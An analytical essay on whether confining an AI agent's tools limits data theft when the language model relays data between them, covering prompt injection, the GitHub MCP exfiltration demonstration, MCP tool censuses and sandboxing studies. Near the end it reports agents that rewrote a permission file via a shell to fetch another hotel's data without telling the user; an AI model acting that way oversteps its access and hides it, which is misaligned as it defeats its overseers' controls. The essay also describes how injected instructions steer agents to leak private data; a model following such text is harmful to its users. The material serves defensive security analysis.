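# Whether confining an AI agent's tools matters when the language model carries data between them

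## What confining a tool means, and what the agent does with its output

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that runs it and lets it use tools. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so the agent needs tools to read a file, look up a bank balance or send an email. A tool is a separate program that the agent can call, often written by a third party. Users who connect several tools to one agent give each tool some of their data, and a dishonest or faulty tool could send that data to someone else. Confinement, an old remedy in computer security, means running a program under restrictions that leave it no way to pass on what it receives.

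How much confining tools achieves for an agent is disputed. The model reads every tool's output and writes the next tool's input, so it can carry data between tools that cannot reach each other. For example, if one tool fetches a bank balance and another sends email, the model can put the balance in an email while both tools work exactly as designed.

### One turn of an agent

The program around the model, the host program, is ordinary software. Developer documentation, such as Anthropic's *How tool use works*, describes how the work is divided between the two. The host program sends the model the user's message and a list of the available tools, each with a description and the form its arguments must take. The model returns text. If that text is a call, it names a tool and gives the arguments, for instance the mail sender with an address, a subject and a body. The model "never runs anything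 on its own", in the documentation's words. The host program extracts the arguments, runs the tool and collects the output. It then sends the model a new request containing the earlier messages, the call and the tool's result. The model may return another call, which the host program handles in the same way, or an answer to the user, which ends the turn. For a few tools, such as web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, but the result still enters the conversation.

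The step to watch for confinement is the return of a tool's result to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The host program adds each tool's output to the end of the prompt, which is the whole text that the model receives, and leaves the earlier text unchanged. Messages and tool calls from earlier turns also stay in the prompt until it grows so long that Codex replaces it with a shorter version. So a balance that the agent looked up for one question is still in the prompt when the model writes its tool calls for later questions.

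That text also contains things that strangers wrote. Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve him for interview, and the model approves him. The candidate never had access to the system and only wrote something it would later process, which security people call indirect prompt injection.

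David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by fixing in advance which part of a query is command and which part is data. He says a language model has no such separation because it processes all its text the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). He therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them.

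Tool results are an obvious place to put such text. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) points out that many agents paste a tool's output into the next prompt, where it can influence later calls. A tool's description can also contain such text, because the model reads it before making any call. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI security, gives a simplified version of an example from the company Invariant Labs, in which a tool adds two numbers and accepts a third argument called "sidenote". Its description tells the model to read a certain configuration file and then pass the contents as the sidenote. If the model complies, the host program delivers the contents to the tool as an argument, so the tool needs no access to the file.

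### Lampson's confined program

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) posed the problem of confinement for the shared computers of the early 1970s. In it, a customer, which is a program with data, wants to use a service, which is a program that somebody else wrote. Techniques already existed to keep the service away from data that the customer had not handed over. But the service needs some data to do its work, and it can leak that data to the service's owner. Lampson thought a leak worse than a wrong result in one respect, because the customer can complain about a wrong result, but a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened. He asked how to confine a program while it runs, so that it can transmit information to no other program "except its caller". Confinement in this sense is a constraint that someone imposes on a program when running it, so it applies whether or not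 the program is trustworthy.

Lampson listed ways a service might leak data. It could keep the data and return it when the service's owner next calls it. It could write the data to a file the owner can read, or send a message to one of the owner's programs. The owner also gets a copy of the customer's bill, so the figures on it can encode some of the data. He credits two other leaks to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. In the first, the service opens and closes a file in a set pattern while another program tests whether the file is locked, reading one bit at a time. In the second, the service varies how heavily it loads the machine, and a program running alongside measures the effect. This second signal is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code makes it reliable as long as the effect is greater than zero.

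Lampson sorted these leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places the service can write to and an unconfined program can read, and he counts the file lock among them. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, were never meant to carry information.

A confined program must first of all be memoryless, that is, it must keep nothing from one call to the next. Beyond that Lampson states three rules:

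- *Total isolation*: a confined program makes no calls on any other program.
- *Transitivity*: if a confined program calls a program that is not trusted, the called program must be confined as well.
- *Masking*: the caller determines everything that a confined program puts into legitimate and covert channels.

Total isolation would be enough to confine a program, but it is impractical because the program could not even call the operating system. Transitivity relaxes this rule by letting a confined program call others that are either confined or trusted. A program is trusted if the customer believes it will neither leak the data nor help a confined program leak it. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. Masking keeps the service from leaking data through its bill or the load it puts on the system. The customer computes the bill from published prices, as with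 an industrial purchase order, and the service may refuse the job but may not change the amount. The operating system holds the service to a pattern of work the customer has specified, if necessary by slowing it down or adding unneeded disk reads. Because this may use a lot of computing resources, Lampson also allowed a less demanding option, which is to limit how much data a covert channel can carry.

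He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) restates that doubt and considers agents that learnt their behaviour instead of programs that somebody specified.

Lampson's definition lets a confined program transmit information only to its caller. That is too strict for agents, because a tool that sends mail must also transmit data to the recipients. For an agent's tools, confinement means restricting a running tool so that it can pass data only to its caller and to destinations that someone has expressly granted it. A weather tool, for example, may contact the forecast service but no other outside service. An undeclared exit is any way for a tool to send data out that its declared function does not include.

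### The caller that the definition exempts

In Lampson's setting, exempting the caller is harmless because the caller is the customer, who owns the data and can do anything with the answer. In an agent, the caller is the host program, which runs the calls that the model writes. The model writes them based on a conversation that may include a stranger's web page. Anthropic tells developers that a tool behaves like any other typed function except that the caller is "a language model choosing which function to call based on the conversation".

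Lampson's conditions catch little when applied to a confined balance tool. Total isolation, relaxed so that the tool may contact the bank, still lets it return the balance to its caller, and from then on the balance is in the prompt. Memorylessness requires the tool to forget the balance, but the host program keeps it. Transitivity extends the constraint to whatever the confined program calls, but this tool calls only the bank. Lampson counts as a call any transfer of control that the confined program causes, and perhaps a forecast containing the words "now send a mail" causes one. But then the rule requires strict confinement of the mail sender, which would prevent it from sending mail. An agent satisfies masking completely because the caller determines the address and body of every mail, and this is how the balance gets out.

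This doesn't make the rules wrong. They protect a customer against a service, and they assume that the customer will look after his own data. An agent puts a language model in the customer's place. The assumption then holds only if the model meets Lampson's standard for a trusted program, which includes not helping another program leak data. Prompt injection is a reason to think that the model does not meet this standard.

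The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, has the same structure. It is the common standard for connecting host programs to tool servers, which are programs that offer one or more tools. The host opens a separate connection to each server. MCP's current architecture page lists among its design principles that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the full conversation and controls whatever passes between servers. *MCP Architecture*, an independent guide on modelcontextprotocol.info, gives the example of a text editor connected to a calculator and a document search. When the user asks for a sum, the document server receives neither the numbers nor the result.

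This separation is weaker than confinement because it limits only what the host program forwards to a server, not what the server does with its own network connection. Bolin explains that Codex applies its sandbox (an enforced limit on which files and networks a program can use) only to its own tool for running shell commands, and leaves MCP servers to supply their own safeguards. The latest revision of the standard, dated 28 July 2026, does not change this. It made the protocol stateless, which means that each request now travels on its own, without an opening handshake or a session, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. A server no longer needs to remember a session, but it can still store what it receives, so a stateless protocol does not make the server memoryless in Lampson's sense.

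The separation stops at the model. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) observe in *Breaking the Protocol* that the prompt mixes the outputs of all servers without recording where each came from, so a response from one server can trigger a call to another. They attribute this to the designers' deliberate choice to make tools easy to combine, which they do not call wrong in itself. According to a March 2026 blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), risk therefore depends on the session, meaning all the tools an agent is using together, and cannot be judged from any one server alone. The architecture makes the host program responsible for what passes between servers. How the host should distinguish transfers the user wants from those an attacker wants is a separate question.

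### A household assistant with six tools

Suppose a family's home computer runs an assistant that has six tools.

| Tool | What it returns | Where its declared function sends data |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | The family's balance | The bank |
| File reader | The family's files | Nowhere |
| Weather forecast | Text from a forecast service | The forecast service |
| Code runner | The output of code that the model wrote | Nowhere |
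| Web page fetcher | Text from any web page | Any web address |
| Mail sender | A confirmation | Any mail address |

The bank balance tool and the file reader are private sources because their output contains data that the family wants kept from others. The page fetcher and the mail sender are outward tools, meaning their declared function sends data to parties outside the family's control. The fetcher sends data because a request for a page is itself a message. If the model writes the balance into the web address it requests, whoever runs that site can read it. Forecasts and web pages bring in text that nobody in the family wrote. The code runner isn't supposed to send data anywhere, but code can open a network connection unless something prevents it, and that connection would be an undeclared exit.

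Suppose someone in the family asks whether they can afford a weekend at the coast and whether it will rain. The model calls the balance tool and then the forecast tool. An attacker who can alter the forecast text has added an instruction to email the balance to a certain address. If the model follows the instruction, it calls the mail sender next, and the host program runs the call. Every tool may have been perfectly confined throughout. The balance tool contacted only the bank, the forecast tool contacted only the forecast service, and the mail sender sent an email to the address it was given. The mail sender would have done the same work, with a different address, if a parent had asked the assistant to email the balance to the other parent.

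So the question is whether confining an agent's tools matters when the model can carry data between them anyway.

One answer is that confining each tool does not matter. Even *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a system for confining agents' code, grants that confining a single process cannot break the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, because a legitimate step often needs all three. Another answer is that confinement still reduces the danger by blocking undeclared ways of sending data out. For this reason, the Model Context Protocol blog relies on sandboxing or network controls for any guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, and the US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), advises operators to sandbox tools and filter outgoing connections. The third answer is to control what the model passes between tools by enforcing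 rules outside the model, based on where each piece of data came from. Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, count this approach among the most principled defences.

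## The case that confining each tool is beside the point

The case against confining tools starts from the household example, where every tool behaved perfectly and the balance still reached a stranger. It has four premises:

1. The model reads the output of every tool that the agent uses.
2. The model can copy any part of what it has read into any later call.
3. Text that an outsider wrote can influence which calls the model makes and what it puts in them.
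4. At least one tool must send data to places that outsiders can read, because the user wants the tool for that purpose.

If the agent also has a private source, data can move from that source into the prompt, then into the arguments of a call to the outward tool, and from there to the attacker. Each tool on this path does only its job, so the path exists however well each one is confined.

The first two premises describe how an ordinary agent works. A host program could make them false by withholding some outputs from the model or rejecting some tool arguments, but that would be controlling what passes between tools, which confining each tool does not do. The premise about outside text is a matter of degree, because a model may ignore an injected instruction one time and follow it another. The argument therefore shows only that an attacker has a way to reach the data, which may fail on any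 given try.

Confinement does affect the last premise. If the family allows the mail sender to write only to three relatives, a stranger gets nothing by mail. The argument therefore requires a tool that is allowed to send data to at least one destination the attacker can read. This requirement is easy to meet, since either a mail sender that can write to anyone or a page fetcher that can request any address is enough.

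Some leaks happen without an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) considers an agent with standard tools and a harmless request. Each tool returns something that reveals little by itself, but the agent may combine the results into an answer that supports a sensitive conclusion about the user, one the task did not require. For instance, a calendar might give only a time and a street address, and a directory might list a clinic at that address. Restricting either tool would not help, since each returned what it should.

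### The argument in terms of capabilities

The argument has an older form in the theory of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference to a resource, such as a file, that also gives its holder the right to use it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) retells the incident that shows why capabilities are useful. Tymshare, an early company that ran computers for many customers at once, had a FORTRAN compiler that could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Customers could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and someone realised that they could name the billing file. The compiler then wrote to that file, although the customer had no right to. Norm Hardy, who noticed this in 1977, named it the confused deputy problem.

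With capabilities, the customer would give the compiler a reference to the output file instead of a name. He has no reference to the billing file, so he cannot pass one.

This remedy controls who receives a reference, but not what a program does with two references it rightly holds. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, distinguish permission, meaning what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes what it can bring about through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice can send messages to Bob, she can send him copies of the text, and Bob then has the authority to read the file without the permission. An agent that can read a file and send messages can give a stranger the same authority by passing on the file's contents.

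In Miller and Shapiro's model, access spreads only along existing connections, so capability systems confine a group of programs by giving it no connection to other groups. The balance tool and the mail sender have no direct connection, but the agent connects them. From the connections alone, one can conclude only that data might pass from one to the other. Ruling that out requires knowing how the agent behaves. Miller and Shapiro rely on such knowledge when they limit access with small programs, whose behaviour a programmer can work out from the code. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, and what it does depends partly on text that strangers supply.

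Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that capabilities can confine programs, but their defence cannot help with agents. They are answering an objection that Boebert published in 1984. In his example, Bob works at the upper of two levels of secrecy. He may read from both levels but write only to the upper one, so that secrets cannot leak downwards. Alice, at the lower level, stores her reference for writing to the lower memory in that memory. Bob picks it up and can then copy secrets to a place that Alice can read. Miller and colleagues reply that nearly all capability systems handle references separately from data, so Bob can read the lower memory without obtaining a reference from it. He therefore never holds both a way to read secrets and a way to write them where Alice can see them, whereas an agent receives both from its user at the outset.

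In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk go further and prove, for a small formal programming language, that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. Capabilities stop many attacks in which the attacker explicitly designates the resource the deputy should use, but they miss others in which the designation is implicit. Injected text resembles the implicit kind, because the attacker supplies only words and the agent uses references it already holds. Capabilities stop every attack if programs obey certain restrictions, but these make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Their alternative is to track where each value came from. The proof concerns unauthorised writing rather than leaks, so it supports the premise that an outsider can steer the agent more than it supports the whole argument.

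Semgrep applies the theory to agents by treating a host program's authority as the union of its tools' authority. A host program connected to a file system, a database, a mailbox and a command shell has the authority of all four. When a request begins in an email, MCP offers no way to limit it to the mail tools.

Tools can do more in combination than a list of their separate powers suggests. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker who injects text through a page fetcher cannot make the fetcher read private files. But if the agent also has a file reader, the fetcher only needs to deliver the text to the model, which can then call the file reader.

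A service that receives the resulting call is unlikely to detect the problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the first agent was only supposed to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and carries out the request. It can check who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's message prompted the call.

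### The GitHub demonstration

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner carried out such a theft through GitHub's own MCP server, a widely used tool server. Programmers keep software projects on GitHub in repositories, which may be public or private. On a public repository, anyone can file an issue, for example to report a bug, and anyone can read the pull requests, which are proposed changes. The server lets an agent use its user's account to read issues and repositories and create pull requests.

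The researchers set up an account with a public repository and several private ones. They filed an issue containing an injected instruction on the public repository, as any stranger could have done. The user in the demonstration asked Claude Desktop, an agent running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the public repository's open issues.

The agent fetched the issues, so the injected instruction entered the prompt. The agent then used the same server to read the private repositories, and their contents entered the prompt too. It wrote some of those contents into a new pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read about the user's private projects, his plan to move to South America and his salary.

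The server did only what it was built to do. Invariant Labs stresses that the problem arises "even with fully trusted tools", unlike its earlier example of the adding tool with the "sidenote" argument, where the tool itself was malicious. All the traffic went to GitHub, so a sandbox that allowed the server to contact only GitHub would still have let the data through. Claude Desktop by default asks the user to confirm each tool call, so the theft works only if the user approves the calls without looking or has set the program to stop asking, which Invariant Labs says many users do.

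The researchers conclude that the fault is not in the server's code and that GitHub alone cannot fix it by patching the server. They recommend giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs. They also propose a rule, enforced outside the model, that compares each call with earlier ones and blocks the agent from using more than one repository per session. Invariant Labs offers software that enforces such rules, so it has some commercial interest in the conclusion that GitHub alone cannot solve the problem.

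GitHub has since added protections to the server that bear on the claim. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the server now scans the inputs of tool calls in public repositories for exposed secrets, such as credentials, and blocks calls that contain them. This would not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary is not a credential. In December, GitHub (2025) introduced two measures against injected text. The server now removes invisible characters and hidden markup from issues and pull requests by default, but it leaves visible instructions in place. An optional lockdown mode also withholds content in public repositories if its author doesn't have permission to change the code. GitHub says this mode covers issues, pull requests, comments and discussions.

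Lockdown mode would probably have kept the planted issue from the agent, so Invariant Labs' claim is too strong as stated. The server could in principle also enforce the rule of one repository per session, since every call in the demonstration went through it. But the user wanted to know what people had reported, and lockdown mode withholds strangers' honest reports along with the malicious ones. GitHub's server also cannot control text or private data that reaches the model through someone else's server.

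### A census of tools

The demonstration doesn't show how common the necessary tools are. Zhao and colleagues tried to count them. They collected MCP servers from two directories, PulseMCP and MCP Market, and from an open list called Awesome MCP Servers, and kept only the servers packaged to run directly. This gave them 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools.

The researchers divided the attack into three stages: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. Their software connected to each server and collected every tool's name, description and expected inputs. A language model used these details to classify each tool by the stages it could perform. Three reviewers checked the classifications and settled disagreements by majority vote. This left 5,666 tools as potential risks.

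The researchers then tested whether the tools worked as described. They ran each tool in Cursor, a programming assistant, with prompts that asked for it by name. Where possible, they planted recognisable text and fake private data, and checked whether the tool brought the text into the conversation, read the data or sent it on. A language model and three reviewers again judged the results. The test confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total. These tools were on 370 servers, or 27.2%.

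| Stage of the attack | What a tool must be able to do | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic ingestion | Fetch text that an attacker may control | 487 | 128 |
| Privacy collection | Read private files, messages or other user data | 406 | 155 |
| Privacy disclosure | Send or publish text to an outside destination | 190 | 96 |

Some tools and servers count towards more than one stage. Two tools can perform all three, and one of these simply runs whatever command the model gives it. (The paper's breakdown of the servers by combination of stages adds up to 368 rather than 370, which hardly affects the result.)

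Zhao and colleagues call these tools "exploitable" because each can perform a stage of the attack when the agent calls it. They did not look for bugs. A page fetcher, for example, counts as exploitable because it fetches pages. The 8.7% is therefore not a rate of defects that programmers could repair. This fits the relay argument, which requires only that tools work as designed.

The 27.2% counts servers that can supply at least one stage of the theft, which needs all three, usually from several servers. It therefore also doesn't measure how many users are at risk, and the census did not cover which servers people install together. The census may also have missed usable tools, because about 30% of the servers required accounts with outside services that the researchers had trouble obtaining, and others needed elaborate setups or failed to run. Some of the tools that dropped out between the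 first count and the second may work for someone with the right account.

To test whether tools could be combined in an attack, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools, favouring popular ones. Nine chains combined tools from different servers at random, and one took all three from a single server. The user's request led the agent to outside content containing an injected instruction, and Cursor ran the tool calls without asking for approval. Nine of the ten chains sent private data to the intended recipient at least once in ten attempts. The chain that failed required the agent to go from a web page to a list of work plans and then to a tool for naming music collections, and the researchers suspect that these tools were too unrelated. The model also mattered. In a further test of one chain, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attempt.

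### Willison's three conditions

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) reduces the argument to three conditions that together allow data theft: the agent can access private data, it reads content that an attacker may control, and it can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. He doesn't list copying between tools as a separate condition because the model does that routinely.

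He advises users never to combine all three, so removing any one of them is enough. The family's question about a weekend at the coast requires the balance and the forecast, but not the mail sender. Disconnecting the mail sender would have closed the route the attacker used, but the page fetcher can also send data out, so it would have to be disconnected too. Other tasks need all three. To answer a letter from the bank, for example, the assistant has to read a message from outside, look at the family's account and send a reply.

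One tool can also supply several conditions at once. A mail tool that reads and sends can access private messages, bring in text from anyone who knows the address, and write to anyone. Willison says the GitHub server also combined all three. Ways for data to leave are easy to overlook, because a request to load an image or a link that the user clicks can carry data out.

Willison lists many earlier thefts of this kind from commercial products and says that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data took out. Closing such a route can therefore help when one vendor controls the whole product. He worries about users who combine tools themselves, because no vendor oversees the combination. He also distrusts products that claim to detect, say, 95% of attacks, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways and 95% is not good enough in web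 security.

### Useless or merely insufficient?

The relay argument shows that confining each tool is not enough to keep private data from an attacker. The people who make this argument generally don't make the much stronger claim that confinement is useless.

Semgrep wants each agent's rights limited to its task. An agent that summarises quarterly reports could read only one folder, for a few minutes, and an injected instruction to delete files would fail because the agent had no right to delete anything. Narrower rights would not help where a task needs both private data and a way to send it out, but they would make that situation rarer. Invariant Labs asks for narrower access to repositories for a similar reason. Zhao and colleagues recommend sandboxing sensitive tools such as file readers and command runners, separating outside text from instructions, and checking for suspicious sequences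 of calls. Willison does not discuss sandboxes in his post, but he advises removing one condition, which could be the agent's way to send data out.

People who build or recommend confinement accept the same limit. *AgentBound* (2025) presents a system that restricts each MCP server to the resources it has permission to use. If an attacker alters a maps server to contact a different host, the system blocks the connection because the permissions allow only Google's maps address. It cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* says that a sandboxed agent with secrets and internet access can still leak them, yet it advises readers to check that their sandbox is on. A post by Tachyon also calls sandboxes useful but insufficient.

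*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the weaker claim that isolating each installed server is not enough. A malicious tool can work through the shared model, so isolation must apply to each capability and each flow of data.

The stronger claim also requires that an attacker who finds other routes closed can use the route through the model just as easily. This is most plausible for a stranger who can only plant text. He has to influence the model anyway, and if the agent can send email to any address, he gains little from a hidden network connection in another tool. It is much less plausible for an attacker who wrote one of the tools, because that tool already receives some of the user's data and, if nothing confines it, can send the data out without going through the model.

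## The case that confining tools still reduces the danger

The first argument for confining tools is that it limits what someone who writes a hostile tool can do. Some of those limits also apply to an outsider who can only plant text.

### Code that needs no help from the model

*AgentBound* prints part of the code of its altered maps server. One function starts with Google's address and then replaces it with another, assembled from lists of numbers that stand for characters. Someone skimming the code would probably miss the new address, and the tool's description gives the model no reason for suspicion. The model makes an ordinary call to look up a place, so the request would go to the attacker even if the model resisted every injection.

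A hostile tool can also take more than the request contains. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool server on the user's own computer typically runs with all of the user's file permissions. The host program may ask the user to approve a call, but approval doesn't limit which files the server opens afterwards. A hostile forecast tool could therefore read the family's saved passwords and send them to its author without the passwords ever appearing in the conversation.

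Tools that aren't malicious can also access things they shouldn't if an attacker influences their arguments. Anthropic's server for Git, a program that records versions of a project's files, had a tool that added files to the next version without checking that they were inside the project's folder. An injected instruction could have made the agent add a login key from elsewhere on the computer and then ask for the pending changes, which would have included the key. Anthropic has since fixed the tool.

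Huang and colleagues tested whether a sandbox stops this. For each suspect tool, their software worked out which folders the tool needed and planted a fake credential outside them. It then made three calls:

1. The attacker's call, without a sandbox, had to return the credential.
2. An ordinary call, inside the sandbox, had to succeed.
3. The attacker's call, inside the sandbox, had to come back without the credential.

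The researchers confirmed 150 cases. In 136, they found the exact planted text in the tool's response. For the other 14, they relied on other evidence, such as a file the tool had written. A plain file path was enough for the attack in 144 cases.

The tests show that a sandbox can block this kind of overreach without recognising the injected instruction, while the tool still does an ordinary job. The figures don't give a success rate for sandboxes, because a case counted only if the sandbox stopped it. The researchers also did not measure how often their software chose the right folders, so a few of the blocked cases may be access that the user would have allowed.

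Confinement gives a stranger fewer private sources to draw on. It limits the faulty Git tool to supplying files from the project, rather than any file the user can read. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every server in a container or virtual machine and ensuring that containers inherit no credentials from the host computer.

### From twelve pairs to four

Suppose any of the household's six tools might contain hostile code and all six can open network connections. The household has two private sources of data, the balance and the files. Data from either source can leave through any of the six tools, which makes 12 pairs of source and exit.

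Confinement lets the balance tool connect only to the bank and the forecast tool only to the forecast service. It blocks the file reader and the code runner from the network entirely. The table shows the ways data can still leave. The outside attacker is someone who runs neither the bank nor the forecast service.

| Tool | Before confinement | After: outside attacker | After: forecast service's maker |
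|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | Exit | Closed | Closed |
| File reader | Exit | Closed | Closed |
| Weather forecast | Exit | Closed | Exit |
| Code runner | Exit | Closed | Closed |
| Web page fetcher | Exit | Exit | Exit |
| Mail sender | Exit | Exit | Exit |
| Pairs with the two private sources | 12 | 4 | 6 |

At least seven of the original 12 pairs need nothing from the model. The balance tool can send out the balance itself. The files are on the same computer as the tools, so any of the six tools can read them and send them out. In the other five, a tool that did not fetch the balance sends it out, so the model normally has to pass it to that tool.

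After confinement, all four of the outside attacker's pairs run through the model, because the page fetcher and the mail sender can no longer read the files directly. Even a hostile mail sender gets only what the model puts in a mail. It could still secretly copy that mail to the tool's author, since it is allowed to send to any address.

The forecast service's maker has a third way to get the balance out, because his tool has to contact his server. If the model writes the balance into the place-name field, the tool sends it to that server, as its permission allows. Confining a tool to its maker's server therefore does not protect the user from the maker. This maker also writes the forecasts, so he can put the instruction in one forecast and receive the balance with the next request.

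Many tools run entirely on their makers' computers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints on the internet in May 2026, although its own search confirmed only about 640 active servers. A user's sandbox can't confine these remote tools. They can't open files on the user's computer, but their makers can keep whatever the agent sends.

### Why the number matters if one is enough

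An attacker needs only one way to get data out, so cutting the pairs from 12 to four doesn't reduce the risk by two thirds. For the stranger who can only plant text, confinement changes little. If none of the tools is malicious, he can try the mail sender, the page fetcher or a program that the model writes for the code runner. He has six pairs before confinement and four after it, and he might well have chosen the mail sender anyway.

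Someone who writes a hostile tool loses much more. Before confinement, the tool's code could send out the family's files every time it ran, with no trace in the conversation. Afterwards, the attacker has to get the model to carry the files out, which may fail. Each attempt to send them is also a tool call that passes through the host program, where a person or a rule can stop it.

Confinement also makes it possible to close the remaining exits. If the family follows Willison's advice and disconnects the mail sender and the page fetcher but confines nothing, four tools still have network access, which leaves eight pairs. With confinement, disconnecting the same two tools leaves the outside attacker with no pairs. Willison's advice therefore depends on confinement when tool code may be hostile.

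### Undeclared connections in real tools

The count assumes that any tool with a network connection might misuse it. *MCP-SandboxScan* gives some evidence of how often real tools make connections that their descriptions don't mention.

The system plants recognisable values in files, call arguments and environment variables, where a tool might pick them up. Environment variables are settings that a program inherits from the computer, and they often include passwords. The system runs the tool in a sandbox if the tool's format allows it. Otherwise, it starts the unmodified server and calls it as a host program would. It chooses tools that look safe to run, and searches the text a model would receive for the planted values and some simple encodings of them. It records signs of network activity separately.

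The researchers started with 100 popular software repositories related to MCP. Only 35 completed a first scan, and most of the others failed to build or start. Of the 35, 33 also completed a more thorough test. In 12 of those 33, a planted value reached text that the model would read. This doesn't make them faulty. For example, one server repeated an invalid argument in its error message.

Network activity is more relevant to the count of exits. Four of the 33 repositories showed network activity even though the scanner had found no tool in them that declared it. In one case the researchers describe, a desktop configuration tool tried to reach an outside host that provides browser support, and the monitor blocked it. The purpose may have been harmless, but a connection of this kind, if left open, is an undeclared exit.

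A clean scan doesn't prove that a program is safe. When the researchers tested the scanning system on 30 programs whose behaviour they knew, it missed two, both of which imitated malware that contacts an attacker's server. A sandbox with no network access would have blocked those connections without having to detect them.

But many tools need the network. The researchers collected details of 1,127 tools from 71 of the repositories, and 500 (44%) declared network access. The true share is probably higher, because browser and cloud tools were counted in separate categories that only partly overlap with this one. Confinement can still limit which destinations these tools reach.

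### Fewer destinations

*Sandlock* describes how to set such limits on Linux. Whoever runs a tool lists the folders it may read and the hosts it may contact. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the folder rules directly. For the host rules, it passes each attempted connection to a supervising program. The supervisor checks the destination against addresses it looked up when the sandbox started, and makes the connection itself if the rules allow it.

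All ten of the paper's checks came out as the rules required, including attempts to read a forbidden file and to contact a forbidden host. These are a developer's tests of its own product. The paper's first author works for Multikernel Technologies, which makes Sandlock and has a commercial interest in the approach.

Suppose a programming agent has four tools confined in this way. The shell, which runs commands, and the file reader can read a project folder that contains a secret key, but neither has network access. The search tool can contact only one search company and the page fetcher can contact any address, but neither can read files. An attacker then injects an instruction to send them the key with a shell command. The model complies, but the command fails because the shell has no network access.

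The model can get around this by reading the key with the file reader and then writing it into a search query. Both calls stay within their permissions, and the key leaves the computer. But the key goes to the search company, where the attacker normally can't read other people's queries. If the model instead puts the key in a web address that the page fetcher requests, the attacker can receive it on his own server.

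As long as the agent has the page fetcher, blocking the shell stops only attackers who did not expect the sandbox, because the others will ask the agent to use the page fetcher from the start. If the search tool is the only one with network access, the attacker also needs some way to read what the search company receives.

Limiting a tool to one host works poorly if the attacker can use the same host, as in the GitHub demonstration. *Sandlock* warns that an approved address can lead to a service an attacker controls. Its rules can also restrict which pages a tool may request, but for encrypted traffic this works only if the tool accepts a certificate that lets the sandbox read its requests.

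Somebody also has to write the rules for each tool, and a rule that is too broad leaves a way for data to get out. *AgentBound* describes generating permissions automatically from the servers' source code and sending 96 sets to the developers for review. The developers who replied accepted 80.9% of them without changes. Generating permissions this way would save much of the work, but a user who relied on them would sometimes get wrong ones.

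Sandlock can also split a task between programs with different permissions. In the paper's example, one program reads a private file and passes the text to a second, which changes it to capital letters but can't open the file. An attacker who takes over the second program gets only what the first passes to it. Sandlock does not check what that text contains, and the paper says that defences based on where data came from are still needed.

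### Less data for the model to carry

A tool's designer can also limit what the tool returns, whatever the model asks for. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) studied this in a hotel management system that keeps many hotels' data in one database and gives some users access to several hotels. In the usual design, the agent names a hotel when it calls the tool, and the server checks that the user has access to it. If someone steers the agent to a different hotel that the user also has access to, the check still passes.

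Baig and colleagues removed the hotel from the tool's arguments. The server instead reads the permitted hotels from a cryptographically signed credential, which the agent cannot forge. They compared this tool with one that takes the hotel as an argument, in a test where the user could see three hotels but was working on one. The agent received a normal-sounding request to fetch another hotel's figures for comparison.

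When the tool accepted a hotel argument, agents tried to fetch the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied it all 26 times. Without the argument, no call to the tool in 56 trials got around the restriction. The data still leaked in 12 of those trials, because the test recorded which hotel was permitted in an ordinary file that some agents could change. These agents used a shell to rewrite the file or create another one, then called the tool again, all without telling the user.

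The researchers attribute these leaks to the test setup, since the deployed system uses signed credentials. Its server rejected all seven requests they made with missing, forged or altered credentials. The leaks are also a good argument for confinement, because the agents could not have changed the permitted hotel if the shell had been unable to write files or start the tool server.

The researchers also kept the hotel argument but added an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. No leaks occurred in 33 trials, including 18 with Claude, which had fetched the data in all 18 trials without the instruction. Prompting can therefore work well, but only while the model follows the instruction. Removing the argument means the model can't choose which hotel's data to retrieve.

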